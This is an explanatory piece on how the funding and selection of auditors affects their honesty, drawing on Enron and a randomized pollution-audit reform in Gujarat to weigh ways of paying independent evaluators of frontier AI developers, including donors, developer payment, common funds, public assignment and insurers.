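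The best-known failure is Arthur Andersen's audit of Enron, which was also paying the firm millions of dollars in consulting fees. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that Andersen ignored signs of fraud. Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act set up an oversight board for auditors and restricted the other services they can sell to the companies they audit. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to be required to change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't require it, and companies still hire and pay their own auditors.

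### An experiment with 473 factories

The strongest evidence on how to fix the problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 a court order has required the state's most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the plant and the state pollution regulator.

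Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certification for filing false reports. Despite these rules, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, given how little they charged. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants in the study that stayed with the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

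Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for some plants and not others. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned 233 at random to new rules for two years, 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
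2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

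Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for fine particles from boilers, but in the repeat readings 59% were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

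Under the new rules that figure fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The improvement didn't come just from better firms joining the scheme, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. Some false reporting continued. The new auditors' figures for boiler particles still bunched below the limit more than the repeat readings did.

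Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants probably cut the most because an honest report exposed them to the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those against plants that exceeded it by less than half.

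The experiment can't show how much of this came from changing who paid, because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package. The sample was too small to test each part separately. The new fee was also nearly double what plants had been paying, so auditors had the money to do the work and more to lose by cheating. Some of the reforms would probably fail on their own. A plant that could still choose its auditor could pick a lenient one even if the fee came from a central pool, and a plant with an assigned auditor could bribe them if no one rechecked the work.

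There is a little evidence about the separate parts. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But this is a comparison over time, not a randomized one, and it concerns what auditors were paid for, not where the money came from.

### Few auditors and few clients

The 80% figure cannot be used to predict the effect of a similar reform in AI. Many reports in Gujarat were largely made up before the reforms, and nobody has produced evidence that AI evaluators routinely invent results. The way the reforms worked is more likely to carry over to AI than the size of their effect, but it would still need some changes.

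Random assignment is easy when there are many auditors. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked in Gujarat, and more of them wanted to join the scheme than it could take. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialist groups assessing frontier AI, including government institutes, had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. A random draw might give a developer's biological risk assessment to a group that works on AI deception. A public body could draw only from groups qualified for each subject, but some subjects might have only one such group. An AI auditor also needs months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is costly, although this gives auditor and client more time to grow close.

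Random checks lose some of their force too. An audit team in Gujarat could take up to 15 plants a year. If each audit had an independent 20% chance of a repeat check, a team that falsified all 15 would face at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.96.

If an overseer had a 20% chance of repeating part of any given audit, an AI auditor with two clients would face a 36% chance (1 − 0.8²) of having at least one audit checked. To deter it as well as an auditor with many clients, the overseer would have to repeat part of nearly every audit. That would at least be possible, because there are so few audits.

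An overseer could more safely repeat the factual parts of an AI audit than the judgments. The factual parts include whether the developer ran a test, on which model, and what the score was. Two technicians who sample the same pipe with the same equipment should get similar numbers, but two competent AI auditors could read the same safety argument and disagree about whether it was good enough, as METR and Anthropic did. A bonus for matching the second auditor might then reward the first for guessing the second's opinion.

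One possible advantage of a small market is that everyone knows everyone's record. Duflo and colleagues think reputation gives auditors better incentives in concentrated markets, but that recent American history suggests it isn't enough without regulatory oversight. In AI, reputation could also discourage auditors from being strict, because the few developers who hire them will know which ones are difficult.

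### Where the money comes from now

AI examiners have made different choices about funding. METR receives donations from individuals, foundations and pooled charitable funds, and Britain's AI Security Institute also supports it. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It no longer accepts donations from employees of frontier developers. In an earlier appeal for funds, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* said METR was open to such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half its funding.

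Refusing money from AI companies can make it harder for a verifier to hire. Barnes explained that METR needs people who understand the latest safety research, whom AI companies also want to hire. METR's recruitment depends partly on how much it can raise, while those companies can draw on their revenue.

AVERI relies on donors as well, and since it does few audits itself, it has few clients to please.

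Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge for their work. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price until the field develops a better way to fund evaluators. It refuses pay that depends on the outcome, and it takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. If Apollo is applying this policy to its pilot at OpenAI, it is charging the company whose claims it is testing.

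Apollo began in 2023 with eight researchers and engineers, start-up donations and a charity as its fiscal sponsor. It has since announced a change from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a business with a public purpose written into its charter. The change makes it easier to raise capital and pay competitive salaries, but it may also give Apollo shareholders who want growth. Its published norms rule out investment by the companies it evaluates but don't mention investors who also own shares in those companies.

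Commercial firms such as Vals AI, which tests models on professional tasks, need paying customers, and how much of a conflict of interest this creates depends on who those customers are. A firm that sells its results to banks choosing a model has a reason to be accurate. If the model's developer pays for the testing, the firm has a reason to please the developer so that it is hired again.

In 2025 OpenAI said it offered compensation to every outside assessor, as direct payment, credits for using its models, or both. Some assessors decline, and the company says payment never depends on the result. OpenAI argues that the field needs stable funding, which is true, but a developer that becomes the field's main source of money will have influence over it even if it attaches no conditions.

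### Credits, shares and access

METR doesn't consider free tokens for developers' models to be funding, but OpenAI counts such credits as compensation. These descriptions can both make sense, depending on what the tokens are for. An evaluator has to use a model to test it, and a factory doesn't pay a safety inspector by letting the inspector in. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, and Barnes wrote that several companies provided them even when METR was not evaluating anything. Those tokens are closer to a grant, because they save METR money it would otherwise have to raise.

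Individual assessors can also have ties to developers. Koivula and Tlaie point out that many of the people best able to examine a frontier developer have worked for one and may still own shares they can't yet sell. Someone whose savings depend on a company's value has an interest in a mild report. Apollo keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of the evaluation of that company. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it can't remove. The hope of a future job with the developer is harder to deal with than a shareholding because a disclosure form wouldn't reveal it, which is why AVERI's paper recommends cooling-off periods.

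Private assessors and government institutes both need access, and this may be their strongest tie to the companies they assess. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that if OpenAI disliked what METR or Redwood said, it could limit their future access or stop giving them free tokens. No one has shown that either group softened a finding for this reason, and METR has published some unwelcome findings.

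Changing who pays the auditor would not solve this problem. Gujarat's auditors depended less on a plant's goodwill, because a plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Even so, about 30% of plants in the study filed no report in a given year, and the new rules didn't clearly change that share. An AI auditor would need a legal right of access and someone prepared to enforce it.

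### Other ways to pay

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the 2025 spending levels they cite ($19 billion to $100 billion). By AVERI's rough prices, even the smallest contribution would pay for several second-level audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, decide who qualified as an assessor, and rotate assessors so that none stayed with one company for too long. The proposal also includes a protected way for assessors to report interference.

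A fund would stop a developer from rewarding or dropping a particular auditor. But developers would still share an interest in lenient audits, and they would supply most of the money. If contributions were voluntary, the largest contributor could threaten to leave. One proposal is to start the fund through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, which would be quick to arrange but would do little to reassure people who distrust the industry. A compulsory levy would remove the threat to leave, but it would require a law and an agency to decide which spending counts.

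A public body could assign the auditor instead, as the EU's rules provide for some large companies' high-risk systems. Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays, because a company that doesn't choose its auditor can't offer it more work in exchange for leniency. But the auditor will want more assignments from the public body, so it may tell officials what they want to hear. Assignment by a public body is therefore an improvement if officials want accurate reports, but less of one if they are also trying to attract AI investment, buying the product themselves, or in a political dispute with the developer.

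Philanthropic money comes from neither the industry nor the state, and it has paid for much of the work so far. The sums can be large. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave the research group Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our funding*. That is more than twice CAISI's annual budget. But donors can change their minds, and Koivula and Tlaie call their support too unpredictable and too small for a whole profession. Many donors to AI risk research also give because they think the risk is serious, so an examiner who depends on them might be slow to report that a danger is small. METR has repeatedly agreed that Anthropic's models posed little risk, which suggests that it can resist this pressure, but a developer who received a bad report might still argue that the donors' views had influenced it.

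Customers could also pay. Brundage and colleagues mention businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated work. A hospital wants to know whether a model is reliable, so its interests are closer to the public's than the developer's are. But each hospital would prefer that another one pay for the audit, and none has much reason to pay for checks on risks to people outside the hospital.

Insurers have a more direct reason to want the truth, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Combining insurance with inspection is an old idea. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association that inspected and insured steam boilers, according to Koivula and Tlaie. This was the beginning of the TÜV organisations, which now inspect everything from cars to medical devices. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves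 particular attention, though they find too little evidence to recommend any one model. Two of the paper's many co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in payment by insurers.

The company's AIUC-1 certificate applies the idea to AI agents by linking certification to insurance. The certificate can help an insurer decide whether to cover an agent and at what price, and the insurer's willingness to risk its own money can give potential buyers some reassurance. This works best if whoever sets the certificate's standard also pays when a certified agent causes damage. If a firm earned fees from certificates and commission from policies while a separate insurer covered the losses, it would profit from every agent that passed and have much the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by the developer.

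Even an insurer that carries the losses has a financial incentive to prevent only the losses it covers. If a policy pays out at most $50 million, a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster is an expected loss of $100 million to society but only $500,000 to the insurer. A 10% chance of a $10 million software failure would cost the insurer $1 million on average, so it would sensibly tell its auditors to look for software failures first. Boilers suited insurance because they exploded one at a time and often enough for insurers to learn the odds. The worst AI risks might affect many policyholders at once, and insurers have no record of past losses from which to set a price.

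Insurers may also refuse to cover AI. AVERI's paper reports that some have asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies, and urges governments to settle the question quickly. An insurer that has excluded a risk has no reason to pay anyone to measure it. Koivula and Tlaie conclude that insurance would need strong liability laws, which would make developers pay for the harm they cause and so want cover. California, by contrast, considered a certificate that would have shielded developers from some claims, reducing the losses that give insurers a reason to check.
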